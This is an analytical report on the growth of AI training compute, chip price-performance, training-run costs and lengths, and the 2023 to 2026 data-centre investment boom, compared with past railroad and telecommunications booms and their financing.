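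The intervals overlap too much to show whether 4.2× or 5× describes recent growth better. The largest runs alone suggest a rate near 4.2×. Training GPT-3 took 3.1 × 10²³ operations in May 2020, GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ in March 2023 and Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ in July 2025. Compute grew 4.5× a year from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 3.9× a year from GPT-4 to Grok 4. After five years, growth of 5× a year yields 2.4 times as much compute as growth of 4.2× a year.

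### More chips, faster chips and longer runs

Training compute is a product of four factors:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × length of run × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. Epoch AI fitted a separate trend to each of the other factors, using models released since 2018 that were among the ten largest at the time. The table shows these trends and each factor's approximate share of the growth on a log scale.

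| Factor | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 1.50× to 1.91× | 40% |
| Length of run | 1.53× | 1.37× to 1.71× | 33% |
| Speed per chip | 1.41× | 1.36× to 1.48× | 27% |

The ranges come from bootstrapping. Epoch drew 500 random samples of models from its list, allowing some models to appear more than once and others not at all, and fitted the trends again for each sample. The spread of the results shows how much the estimated trends depend on which models are in the data. The ranges don't account for errors that affect every model, or for bias caused by companies that don't disclose their training runs.

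The product of these trends differs from the 4.17× a year that Epoch measured directly because some models have incomplete records. For models with complete records, the three factors together grew 4.27× a year. Across Epoch's bootstrap samples, the difference between that rate and the direct one ranged from −0.4 to 0.7, which is consistent with zero.

Rising utilisation could also explain the gap. Estimates of utilisation exist for only 22 models and show growth of about 1.1× a year, which would account for 7% of the total growth in compute. But for models with complete records, the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run already account for all the growth in compute, which leaves little for utilisation to explain.

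The split depends somewhat on which models are included. The number of chips accounts for 48% of the growth if the sample is limited to models that were among the five largest at release, instead of the ten largest. Starting in 2017 instead of 2018 raises the growth in speed per chip to 1.6× a year.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that the number of chips in the leading machines and the speed of each chip both grew 1.6× a year from 2019 to 2025, so total performance grew 2.5× a year. The performance of the leading company-owned machines grew faster, at 3.0× a year, measured in each chip's fastest number format. Training runs also became 1.4× longer each year, and 3.0 × 1.4 gives 4.2×, which matches the measured annual growth of training compute.

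The largest company-owned machines had about ten times the performance that the largest known training runs needed. Developers could therefore have made their largest runs several times bigger without building a larger machine, but only by taking chips away from other work.

### What the growth cost

Performance per dollar usually grows more slowly than performance per chip, because faster chips tend to cost more. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's GB300, which buyers began to receive in volume in 2025, has about 200 times the performance of the P100 and costs about 5.5 times as much, after inflation, as the P100 did in 2016. Over those nine years, performance grew 1.8× a year, price 1.2× and performance per dollar 1.5×. Measured in logarithms, buyers therefore paid for about a third of the gain in performance through higher prices.

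Epoch measured the price-performance of AI chips by dividing the total computing power sold each quarter by what buyers paid for it. The data cover 24 types of chip from early 2023 to the end of 2025. The fitted trend is 1.49× a year after inflation, with a 90% interval of 1.36× to 1.66×. Price-performance rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, while most of the money went on Nvidia's H100, and then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation. Because the trend is fitted to less than three years of data with one large jump, it could change a lot when the next generation arrives.

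Measured price-performance also depends on who designs the chips. Epoch prices Nvidia's chips at what customers pay, which includes Nvidia's large profit margin, but Google's and Amazon's own designs at what those companies pay their manufacturers. This is partly why Google's TPU v6e has 2.5 times the performance per dollar of Nvidia's GB300. If companies switch from Nvidia's chips to their own, measured price-performance rises even if no chip improves.

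The measure also multiplies each operation by the number of bits it handles, so a chip doesn't score higher for doing more operations by using shorter numbers. Epoch's estimates of training compute count every operation equally, whatever its precision. Developers who switch to shorter number formats therefore get more operations per dollar than the 1.49× trend implies.

*Trends in AI* puts the growth in training costs at 3.5× a year. Multiplying this by the 1.49× annual gain in price-performance gives 5.2×, close to the 5× that Epoch measured for training compute. On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for 76% of this growth and price-performance for 24%.

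The three rates cover different periods. The compute trend starts in 2020 and the chip price data in 2023, and Epoch gives no start date for the cost trend. Epoch usually estimates training costs from chip-hours and chip prices, so the cost figure probably already reflects price-performance, which weakens the agreement between the rates as evidence. Other combinations of measurements give different splits.

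| Growth of compute | Growth of spending | Growth of operations per dollar | Share from efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.2× (product of the other two) | 3.5×, measured | 1.49×, measured since 2023 | 24% |
| 5×, measured since 2020 | 3.7×, implied | 1.35×, measured earlier by Epoch | 19% |
| 4.2×, measured since 2018 | 3.2×, implied | 1.32×, from supercomputers since 2019 | 19% |
| 4.2×, measured since 2018 | 2.4×, measured since 2016 | 1.75×, implied | 39% |

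The 1.75× in the last row is faster than any directly measured growth in chip price-performance, but shorter number formats could explain it. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* attributes to them an eightfold reduction over ten years in the power needed for a given amount of training, or 1.23× a year. If they saved chip time at the same rate, then better chips (1.32×), shorter number formats (1.23×) and higher utilisation (1.1×) would together improve operations per dollar by about 1.8× a year. Efficiency might then account for nearly two fifths of the growth in compute. Spending still accounts for more than 60% of the growth in every row, so it is the main driver whichever figures are right.

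### Reconciling the cost estimates

Estimates of yearly cost growth range from 1.9× to 3.5×. Spending would double every 13 months at 1.9×, every 9.5 months at 2.4×, and every 6.6 months at 3.5×.

The 2.4× figure comes from *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, which multiplied the chip-hours of each run by the depreciated price of the chips, then added the cost of energy and 23% for networking. As a check, the paper also priced the same runs at cloud rental rates and got 2.5× a year (90% interval 2.1× to 3.1×). Developers with their own hardware don't pay those rates, but the similar result suggests that the trend doesn't depend much on the assumptions about depreciation.

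The 1.9× figure, from *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, is for the purchase price of a whole machine, so it doesn't reflect longer runs. Growth of 1.9× in hardware and 1.4× in run length would make the amortised cost grow 2.7× a year, more than enough to explain the 2.4× figure. The 2.4× series covers only chips, other hardware and energy, so the paper can't be right to also attribute part of the gap between 1.9× and 2.4× to staff costs.

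The 3.5× figure is harder to reconcile. Compute for the largest language models grew 5× a year after 2020, compared with 4.2× a year since 2018 for the largest models in general. With the same improvement in price-performance, that difference would raise annual cost growth only from 2.4× to about 2.9×. The estimated costs of GPT-3 and Grok 4 fit the 2.4× trend better. Had costs grown 3.5× a year between them, Grok 4 would have cost about $2.8 billion instead of about $500 million. Both costs are rough estimates, and Epoch may have fitted its trend to a different group of models, but 3.5× looks too high for the record-setting runs up to 2025.

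The supercomputer study extrapolates its trends from xAI's Colossus in March 2025 to a $200 billion machine that would need 9 gigawatts in June 2030. The machine would contain about two million chips, and its buildings would cost roughly another $90 billion. The power needs of leading supercomputers double every year because performance grows 2.5× a year and performance per watt only 1.34×.

So far, the largest machines are ahead of this projection, which implied a leading system equivalent to 500,000 H100 chips in June 2026 and one million in June 2027. In November 2026, Epoch put the largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, at the equivalent of 1.5 million. The first Colossus had 200,000 chips, so growth between the two was about 3.3× a year. The two sources calculate H100 equivalents slightly differently, and a single site can be far from the trend. The projection also included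 government machines, whose performance grew only 1.9× a year, and the study covered only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity.

### How long a training run can last

Longer training runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Epoch AI estimates that the length of runs for the largest language models has grown about 1.4× a year since 2020, compared with 1.2× a year since 2010 for notable models in general. A longer run needs no additional chips, but it delays the finished model, and competitors who start later can use better hardware and methods.

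Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, worked out when this delay stops being worthwhile. Suppose a developer has a fixed budget and must finish a model by time *T*. If it buys chips and starts training at time *S*, and operations per dollar improve at a rate *g*, the total compute it gets per dollar is proportional to

e^(gS) × (T − S)

A later start buys better chips, which increases the exponential term, but leaves less time to use them. The product is largest when

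T − S = 1/g

With hardware improving at 0.28 a year (about 1.32×), the best length is 3.6 years. But algorithms improve too, and a developer usually has to choose its training method before the run starts, so the rate of algorithmic progress must be added to *g*. Using the slower estimates of that progress available in 2022, Sevilla and colleagues got 1.2 years. Epoch later assumed that algorithms improve 3× a year and hardware 1.35×, which gives

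1 / (ln 3 + ln 1.35) = 1 / 1.40 = 0.71 years

or 8.6 months, with an interval of 6 to 14 months.

If a developer has to buy all its chips at the start, a growing budget shortens the best length for a training run further, because waiting also gives the developer more money to spend. With the 2022 figures, the limit falls to 6.5 months. But developers can add chips during a run, which removes much of the reason to wait. Sevilla and colleagues included this option in May 2026 and got 10.2 months. They also noted that runs may be shorter in practice because hardware fails often, and because developers who rent chips can wait until near the deadline and then use a very large number of them briefly.

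Estimates of when training runs will reach their duration limit vary by about two years. Epoch expects runs to reach its nine-month limit around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* assumes a one-year limit, which runs would reach around March 2029. The estimates differ partly because they start from different run lengths. They imply that the longest runs of mid-2025 took between three and five months.

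Once runs stop getting longer, training compute grows only as fast as the computing power used for each run. Removing the growth in run length lowers the annual rate from 5× to 3.6× (5 ÷ 1.4), or from 4.2× to 2.7× (4.2 ÷ 1.53). The analysis with the one-year limit gives 3.2×, based on the compute each model's hardware could have supplied in a full year, but only 19 models had enough data. It also puts growth in the computing power used for the largest runs at 2.4× a year. These two rates should be about the same, so the pace after the limit is uncertain.

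Developers could keep training compute growing at 5× a year by adding chips faster. Some have already trained a single model across several sites, as Google did for Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI for GPT-4.5. But the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5× a year since 2024, down from roughly 6× in 2023. If the largest runs grow faster than the world's supply of computing power, they must take a larger share of it each year, which can't continue indefinitely.

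### What the estimates leave out

Epoch's list of notable models with compute estimates ends in September 2025, and Grok 4 has the highest estimate on it. Companies have not disclosed enough about their leading 2026 models for reliable estimates of training compute. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, released earlier that year, so a company's newest model is no longer reliably its largest training run.

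If the 5× trend continued after Grok 4, the largest run of November 2026 used about 4 × 10²⁷ operations. A machine the size of Colossus 2 could do that in about 80 days at 40% utilisation. So the hardware for such a run exists, but nobody outside the companies knows whether one has taken place.

More recent estimates cover whole companies rather than individual models. OpenAI's computing power grew around 4× a year in 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists November 2026 estimates that Anthropic's compute spending was growing 4× a year and OpenAI's 3×. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. These totals include research experiments and serving customers, so spending on the largest training runs could have grown faster or slower. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip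 Users explorer* (2026) describes estimates of five leading developers' computing capacity, which limits how large each company's training runs could be.

Counting operations also misses some of the improvement in AI hardware. Running a trained model, known as inference, depends on memory and the connections between chips as well as on arithmetic speed. Epoch found in November 2026 that the world's capacity for agentic inference, in which a model works through a task in many steps, had grown 4.6× in a year, while capacity measured in 8-bit operations had grown 2.6×. This affects training too, because in reinforcement learning a model uses inference to generate many attempts at a task, then learns from the better ones. The cost of generating those attempts may be falling faster than the 1.49× trend in chip price-performance implies.

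## The AI investment boom of 2023 to 2026 beside earlier booms

AI laboratories rent many of the computers they train their models on, so training compute can keep growing only if someone keeps building data centres. Most of the money for them comes from the five hyperscalers. Van Nieuwerburgh puts their combined capital spending at about $97 billion in 2020 and more than $400 billion in 2025, and expects it to pass $800 billion in 2026. By these figures, spending grew about 1.3× a year from 2020 to 2025 and would roughly double in 2026.

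In 2026, for the first time, the five companies' combined capex is higher than their combined operating cash flow, the cash their businesses bring in before they buy long-lived assets.

### What the companies are spending

Large companies tell investors how much they expect to spend and revise the figure every quarter. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) collects the four largest spenders' forecasts for calendar year 2026, in billions of dollars.

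| | Forecast in January | Forecast in July | Forecast in October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | over 140 (estimate) | 175 | 170 |
| Total | over 640 | 720–745 | 720–740 |

The four companies' combined spending forecast for the year rose by roughly $90 billion in the first half and has barely moved since. Microsoft lowered its forecast because outside companies were late in delivering computing capacity. The four companies spent more than $210 billion from July to September, 84% more than a year earlier. That brought their spending for the year to over $515 billion, and the forecast leaves $205 billion to $225 billion for the last quarter, about the same as in the third.

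Oracle plans to spend $92.5 billion in the fiscal year ending in May 2027, according to *Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht* (2026), an article on a German investment site. Adding that to the midpoints of the other forecasts gives about $820 billion, in line with Van Nieuwerburgh's projection. The article also lists SpaceX, which now owns the Colossus data centres, at $85.6 billion, and two smaller cloud companies, CoreWeave and Nebius, at $65 billion together. The total for all eight companies is about $970 billion, though this counts some capacity twice if Microsoft records leases on computers that the smaller companies bought.

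*The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve note by Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), gives two reasons for caution in using capex to measure AI investment. Capex includes spending unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, which makes the measure too high. It also leaves out much of the capacity that companies lease, which makes the measure too low, and this second error grows as leasing spreads. Higher prices also account for some of the increase in capex. Microsoft's finance chief cited the rising cost of memory and storage as one reason the company's spending will accelerate in 2027.

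### The Brookings estimate

In the paper he presented at the Brookings Institution in September 2026, Van Nieuwerburgh estimated how much the whole American buildout will cost. He began with a single AI campus that draws 200 megawatts. Cooling and other overheads take about a sixth of the power, which leaves 167 megawatts for computers. A rack of 72 Nvidia chips draws roughly 142 kilowatts, so the campus holds about 1,170 racks. The building costs $2.2 billion, the extra power infrastructure $0.4 billion and the computing equipment $5.6 billion, for a total of $8.2 billion. Five such campuses draw a gigawatt, so each gigawatt of capacity costs $41 billion.

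He then multiplied this by the capacity developers are planning. He expects them to complete 183 gigawatts in the United States by 2032, compared with about 57 gigawatts installed now, according to CNA. At $41 billion per gigawatt, that capacity would cost $7.5 trillion. He also expects them to have started another 118 gigawatts by then, which they will finish after 2032. His total for 2025 to 2032 is $10.3 trillion, so the later projects must account for the other $2.8 trillion, a little under 60% of their full cost.

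Spending of $10.3 trillion over eight years averages $1.29 trillion a year. The reported share of GDP, 3.63%, fits an economy that starts at $30.8 trillion in 2025 and grows about 4% a year.

Van Nieuwerburgh's March draft used the same cost per gigawatt and put spending at 2.8% of GDP. It assumed 200 gigawatts, no spending on later projects and GDP growth of 5% a year. The September estimate is higher mostly because it includes money spent on unfinished sites, which adds about 1.0 percentage point. It also assumes less completed capacity, which lowers the share by about 0.2 points, and slower GDP growth, which accounts for the rest of the difference.

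Spending so far is lower than either average. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, estimate that the largest American technology companies' spending on computing clusters in 2026 is about $670 billion, or 2% of US GDP. Epoch AI assumes that hyperscalers spend about 70% of their capex in the United States and the rest abroad. The table is based on the assumption that US GDP is 5% higher in 2026 than in 2025.

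| | Amount | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Van Nieuwerburgh's March projection, 2025–2032 | $8.2 trillion | 2.8% a year |
| His September projection, 2025–2032 | $10.3 trillion | 3.6% a year |
| September projection without sites finished after 2032 | $7.5 trillion | 2.6% a year |
| Five hyperscalers' worldwide capex, 2025 | over $400 billion | 1.3% |
| Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026 | $670 billion | 2% |
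| Five hyperscalers' worldwide capex, 2026 | $820 billion | 2.5% |
| The American 70% of that | $575 billion | 1.8% |

The September projection therefore requires spending to keep rising. If we count the hyperscalers' worldwide capex for 2025 and 2026 toward the projected total, about $9.1 trillion remains for the following six years, or $1.5 trillion a year. That is nearly twice what the five companies are spending in 2026.

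The result is proportional to the number of gigawatts, which is the least certain input. The March draft took its 200 gigawatts from announced and planned projects, and developers often announce sites they never build. If they completed less than about 62% of the September pipeline, the AI buildout would take a smaller share of GDP than his estimate for railroads. The result could also be too low, because multiplying capacity by cost includes the cost of the computers at each site only once. Companies usually replace AI chips after four to six years, so many of the sites that opened first would need new ones before 2032.

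### Comparing the booms

Van Nieuwerburgh concluded that AI would absorb a larger share of US output than any earlier infrastructure boom. The table gives average yearly investment as a share of US GDP from both versions of his paper. The September figures come from CNA and from Prospect's *AI's railroad to corruption*. For canals and electrification, these sources show only that the share was lower than for railroads.

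| Boom | Years | March | September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canals | not given | not included | under 2.24% |
| Railroads | 1865–1890 (March), 1870–1890 (September) | 2.4% | 2.24% |
| Electrification | 1905–1925 | 1.1% | under 2.24% |
| Interstate highways | 1956–1973 | 1.6% | just over 1% |
| Telecommunications | 1996–2003 | 0.8% | just over 1% |
| AI data centres | 2025–2032 | 2.8% | 3.63% |

The estimates for highways and telecommunications changed by a quarter or more in six months, although nothing new had happened in either industry, so differences of half a percentage point between booms mean little.

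The railroad average also includes long slumps, whereas Van Nieuwerburgh assumes no slumps in the eight years he uses for AI. As a share of GDP, AI spending in 2026 is about half of railroad spending at its 1871 peak.

Another method is to compare how far investment rose from the start of each boom. In a chart from the asset manager Vanguard, AI investment was about 1.1 percentage points above its starting level between its third and fourth years. Railroads and post-war car manufacturing each peaked at around 1.3 points near the fifth year, and telecommunications peaked at 1.2 a little later. AI investment had not yet risen as far as in the earlier booms, but it was rising faster.

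AI spending as a share of GDP also overstates its contribution to GDP, because American companies import much of their computing equipment. Soto and colleagues found that in some quarters these imports offset much of the investment's effect on growth. Nineteenth-century railroads bought a larger share of what they needed domestically.

What the money buys may matter more than any of this. Kshirsagar argues in *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* that investors lost money when the railroad, electricity and telecommunications bubbles burst but society kept useful infrastructure, and that the generative AI boom may not leave the same benefit. The mix of spending partly supports his argument. About two thirds of the cost of an AI campus is computing equipment, which will be out of date in a few years, while railroad track and fibre-optic cable lasted for decades.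 The buildings and power connections would survive, but they make up less of the cost.

### The telecommunications boom

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 opened American local telephone markets to competition as people were starting to use the internet. Investors expected enormous demand for data. Executives repeated the claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing more than twelvefold a year. Traffic had grown that fast for a short time in the mid-1990s, but by the end of the decade it was doubling about once a year.

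The *World Development Report* (World Bank, 2026) points out that a 100-day doubling is very close to the 3.4-month doubling that OpenAI measured for AI compute in 2018. The two rates were also equally short-lived, a similarity the report does not mention.

Publicly traded telecommunications companies raised their capital investment from $47 billion in 1995 (0.6% of US GDP) to $121 billion in 2000 (1.2%), or about 21% a year. They borrowed heavily, and equipment makers such as Lucent lent customers money to buy their products. Several companies laid fibre along the same routes between cities, each expecting to win a large share of the traffic.

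In 2002 only 2.7% of the fibre was in use. This slightly exaggerates the overbuilding, because digging a trench costs much more than the glass, which makes it sensible to lay spare strands. But engineers had also learned to send many colours of light down a single strand, each carrying its own data. One strand could now carry as much data as dozens had before, so companies needed fewer strands just as they finished laying more.

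Share prices peaked in March 2000, and lenders withdrew soon after. The industry had debts of about $1 trillion by the time of the crash, and 23 companies went bankrupt. WorldCom, the largest of them, failed in July 2002 after admitting that it had recorded billions of dollars of ordinary running costs as capital investment to inflate its profits. Its bankruptcy was the largest in American history up to then. Investment across the industry fell by roughly half within three years.

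The cost of moving data kept falling. A connection to the wider internet cost about $1,200 a month for each megabit per second in 1998, $675 in 2000, $5 in 2010 and less than $1 in 2015, according to contract prices that the network consultant William Norton collected. Prices fell about 25% a year in the two years before the crash and almost 40% a year in the ten years after it.

Some of that fall in prices was a transfer from the investors who had paid for the fibre. Buyers picked up bankrupt companies' networks for a fraction of what they had cost to build, and owners with little debt could charge less. The rest came from better equipment at the ends of the cables, which raised the capacity of existing strands without new digging. Traffic kept growing, as freight had after the railroad panics, and over the years it filled much of the unused fibre. Unlike the fibre, a computer chip bought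 in 2002 would not have stayed useful for twenty years.

### Whether revenue can catch up

Van Nieuwerburgh calculated that AI companies would need about $3.7 trillion in annual revenue by 2032 for investors to earn the return they expect. He estimated the current combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at around $100 billion, so revenue would have to grow roughly 80% a year.

That starting point leaves out what other companies, such as Google and Microsoft, earn from AI. Starting from $150 billion would lower the required growth only to about 70% a year. The bigger difficulty is the $3.7 trillion itself, which would be 9% of US output in 2032 if GDP grows 4% a year. Customers will be spread around the world, and it would be a little over 2% of world output, but that is still nearly half the share the world now spends on all information technology. Unless AI makes the economy larger, businesses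 and consumers would have to pay for it with money they now spend on other things, such as wages.

Demand for computing is growing quickly. In the third quarter of 2026, revenue rose 39% at Amazon's cloud business, 48% at Microsoft's and 103% at Google's. Amazon's cloud customers have signed contracts for another $578 billion. But AI laboratories are among the largest of these customers and pay partly with investors' money, so their contracts reflect what investors expect of AI as well as what its users already pay for.

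Some companies have found it harder to sell AI to the final customer. Alphabet's managers acknowledged that AI answers and the Gemini chatbot did not yet earn as much advertising revenue as ordinary search links, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the *Financial Times*. After the October results, the largest technology companies lost almost $900 billion in market value, more than half of it at Alphabet.

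### Borrowing to build

Free cash flow is operating cash flow minus capex. Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had a combined free cash flow of $36.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025. A year later it was minus $45.2 billion, and Meta's was negative for the first time since the company went public in 2012. Microsoft's was still positive, at $18.6 billion.

In January 2026, *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, described the move from cash to debt, which has gone much further since. The five hyperscalers issued $218 billion of highly rated bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). Alphabet plans to sell securities worth $85 billion, and Meta plans to raise $95 billion with support from the chipmakers Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom. The chipmakers would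 be helping a customer buy chips, much as Lucent helped its customers buy its equipment.

Companies also borrow in ways that don't appear on their balance sheets. Van Nieuwerburgh's main example is Hyperion, a two-gigawatt data centre that Meta is building. Meta sold 80% of the project to the investment firm Blue Owl for about $2.5 billion. The joint venture then borrowed $27 billion, so debt paid for about 90% of a $30 billion project. The $30 billion is close to what his figures give for two gigawatts of buildings and power connections, so it probably leaves out the chips.

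Meta will rent Hyperion from 2029 on four-year leases, which it can renew until the debt matures in 2049. If it leaves early, the venture sells the site and Meta must pay any shortfall below a guaranteed minimum price, so lenders are protected as long as Meta can pay. Under American accounting rules, Meta reports neither the future rent nor the guarantee as a debt, even though it will certainly owe one of them. The arrangement costs at least one percentage point more in interest than Meta's own bonds would, or over $5 billion in total. The credit-rating agency Moody's found that hyperscalers had about $970 billion of lease commitments, of which $660 billion was off their balance sheets.

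Van Nieuwerburgh told reporters that the opacity of these vehicles reminded him of the subprime mortgage crisis, though he did not think distress was imminent. The railroads may be a closer precedent, since they had to keep selling bonds to finish lines that earned nothing yet. Today's largest borrowers are much stronger than the Northern Pacific was. Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon could cut their capex and still be profitable, which a half-built railroad could not do. The smaller cloud companies are more exposed. Their shares have swung widely because investors fear that rising interest rates will make borrowing too expensive or that lenders will pull back, the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported in *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手 CoreWeave、Nebius盤後重挫* (2026).

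Total available funding doesn't look like the tightest limit. The Daily Star's *AI dreams crash into stark $7tn reality* estimates that about $7.5 trillion could be available from cash flow, bonds, loans and securitised debt, compared with an estimated cost of $6.6 trillion. That margin is only 14%, and it assumes that lenders stay willing to lend, which they did not do in 1873 or 2001.

Existing contracts would also delay any fall in spending. 聯合新聞網's *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出* (2026) reported that Alphabet had $924 billion of purchase commitments at the end of September and another $152 billion of obligations that include leases not yet begun. If Alphabet decided to stop expanding, it would still have to pay for some time, as British shareholders still owed instalments after the railway mania ended.

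### Power and politics

Power infrastructure makes up only about 5% of the cost of Van Nieuwerburgh's campus, but a campus without a grid connection earns nothing. The 183 gigawatts, running constantly, would use as much electricity as about 155 million average American households, more than the country has. According to his March draft, grid capacity and permits are the main constraint in many places and can take several years to secure.

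In June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approved a reform intended to cut the wait for a grid connection from several years to about 90 days. AEI's *AI infrastructure is a new asset class* objects that the commission cannot speed up permits for transmission lines or build power stations. Developers can build a gigawatt-scale data centre in about two years, according to Epoch AI, so supplying the electricity could easily take longer. Power shortages would probably spread the same total spending over more years, lowering its share of GDP in each.

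Politics could have a similar effect. CNA reports that some localities have become reluctant to host data centres, that Federal Reserve officials are considering whether the construction boom is adding to inflation, and that some AI executives have suggested a slower pace of development for safety. If the Federal Reserve concluded that the boom was adding to inflation, it could keep interest rates higher, which would hurt the companies that depend on debt. A safety pause in training would have less immediate effect on capex, because a laboratory could use the same chips to serve customers, but it would matter if it lasted long enough for companies to cancel orders. The October forecasts show no sign of cancellations, since the only company to lower its figure blamed late deliveries.

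Unlike Apollo, the AI buildout has no goal whose completion would cause spending to fall.

### Signs of slowing and speeding up

Only some measures of the boom have slowed. Growth in the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter fell from roughly 6× a year in 2023 to 2.5×. After allowing for price-performance, growth in spending on those chips fell from almost 6× a year to about 1.7×.

The sixfold growth could not have lasted. The largest cloud companies' total capex barely rose in 2023 because they bought AI chips with money they would otherwise have spent on warehouses, offices and ordinary servers, and that kind of growth ends when chips fill the budget. About three quarters of Microsoft's capex now goes to short-lived assets such as processors, while a year earlier the share was half. Total capex rose 30% over that year, so spending on short-lived assets nearly doubled. Even if Microsoft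 stopped constructing buildings and moved the remaining quarter to short-lived assets, that spending would rise by only another third. After that, chip purchases can grow only as fast as total capex.

Forecasts for 2027 imply that capex will grow more slowly than in 2026 but still quickly. Bank of America estimates that the hyperscalers will spend up to $1,163 billion, about 1.4 times the 2026 total, which would leave them with a combined cash shortfall of about $163 billion. Alphabet reportedly expects to spend more than $300 billion, about 1.5 times as much as in 2026, though its finance chief has promised only a significant increase. SpaceX plans to spend $278 billion, more than three times its 2026 figure, and that plan depends on investor sentiment. Oracle, the first of the five hyperscalers to say when its capex will peak, expects the highest spending in fiscal years 2027 and 2028,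 when it plans to pass 10 gigawatts of capacity, and a decline in 2029.

By contrast, Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which helps Google design and produce its own AI chips, shipped twice as much computing power in those chips in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second. Shipments jump when a new chip arrives, so one quarter doesn't establish a trend.

Compute spending at Anthropic (4× a year) and OpenAI (3×) is growing faster than the capex that supplies it. Anthropic is now spending at a rate of close to $40 billion a year, about 5% of the five hyperscalers' capex. If its spending kept growing 4× a year while capex grew 1.8×, it would equal all of that capex in under four years. Before then, Anthropic would have to take computing away from the hyperscalers' other customers, persuade the hyperscalers to build much faster, or slow its own spending growth.

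## How many doublings of AI spending are left

AI spending has no set goal that would end it once met, so it could keep rising until it reaches a ceiling or investors stop paying. The lifetime formula converts an assumed ceiling into a date, but the date depends on which spending we count. All AI investment took about 2.5% of US output in 2026, so it is one doubling from 5% and two from 10%. The largest training run probably costs around $2 billion, so its cost could double more than seven times before reaching 1% of US output.

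### All AI investment

The 2.5% is the five hyperscalers' worldwide capex of about $820 billion divided by US output of about $32.3 trillion. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (2026), Wachter and Wachter got 2.4% from the companies' earlier forecasts and estimated 3.4% for 2027. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives 3% because it uses the annual rate that spending was approaching during the year instead of the year's total. The companies' October forecasts also imply an annual rate of about 3% for the last quarter.

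Nobody knows how large a share of output AI investment can reach, but we can compare it with two historical shares. American railroad investment reached 5% of output or slightly more in 1871, and military spending reached 9.3% in 1968, during the Vietnam War. The table shows when AI investment would reach 5% and 10% of output, counting from the middle of 2026, if output grows 5% a year.

| Growth of spending per year | Basis | Reaches 5% | Reaches 10% |
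|---|---|---|---|
| 2.05× | Increase from 2025 to 2026 | mid-2027 | mid-2028 |
| 1.7× | Epoch AI's estimate of the hyperscalers' steady rate | end of 2027 | spring 2029 |
| 1.4× | Bank of America's estimate for 2027 | late 2028 | spring 2031 |

Quarterly figures are too uneven to show which growth rate is right. Fitzgerald found that the four largest spenders' capex rose 22% between the second and third quarters of 2026, equivalent to 2.2× a year, but the companies' forecasts imply almost no rise in the fourth quarter. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, expects industry spending to reach "multiple trillions a year by 2028 or 2029", according to Wachter and Wachter. Two trillion dollars in 2029 would be a little over 5% of US output.

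These dates compare worldwide spending with American output. Counting only the hyperscalers' American spending, 1.8% of output in 2026, makes each date about nine months later if spending grows 1.7× a year. Worldwide spending is only 0.7% of world output, which is roughly $125 trillion, and would have to double nearly three times to reach 5%. The American comparison is better for judging strain on construction, power and the labour market, but the world comparison is better for judging who could pay, since the companies sell and borrow almost everywhere.

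One more doubling would raise spending to more than $1.6 trillion a year, over twice the hyperscalers' current operating cash flow. Unless their income grows very quickly, they would have to borrow much of the difference. LaC News24 reports that Goldman Sachs expects their debt to grow by another $400 billion in 2027.

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) argues that money is unlikely to be the immediate limit, citing Anthropic's example. In November 2025, when its revenue was running below $9 billion a year, Anthropic announced $50 billion of infrastructure. Investors have since lent nearly that much, about $15 billion for five data centres and $34.5 billion for Google's AI chips. A separate company buys the chips, leases them to Anthropic for five years and repays the lenders from the lease payments. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, has agreed to cover most losses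 on $30 billion of the debt. The largest part of that debt pays 5.75% interest, while the $4.5 billion without Broadcom's support pays 8.5%.

Lenders were therefore willing to rely on Anthropic alone for only 13% of the chip loan. For the rest, they relied mainly on a supplier that profits from the sale. The two sets of loans together also equal only 0.15% of US output. The companies behind the chip loan want to finance more than 20 gigawatts the same way by 2028. At the price of the first deal, that would take about $700 billion, and raising it would be much stronger evidence of how much lenders are willing to lend.

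### The cost of one training run

If the largest run has an amortised cost of $1 billion and the ceiling is 1% of US output, or about $320 billion, the cost can double 8.3 times before reaching the ceiling. That takes 4.6 years if the cost grows 3.5× a year, Epoch AI's figure for training costs. It takes 5.8 years at 2.7× a year, the rate needed for compute to grow fourfold each year if a dollar buys 1.49 times as much computing each year. Growth in US output over that time adds two to four months.

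A realistic starting cost has to be extrapolated from Grok 4, which cost $500 million in July 2025. If costs have since grown 2.4× a year, the largest training run at the end of 2026 cost about $1.7 billion, or $2.9 billion if they have grown 3.5× a year.

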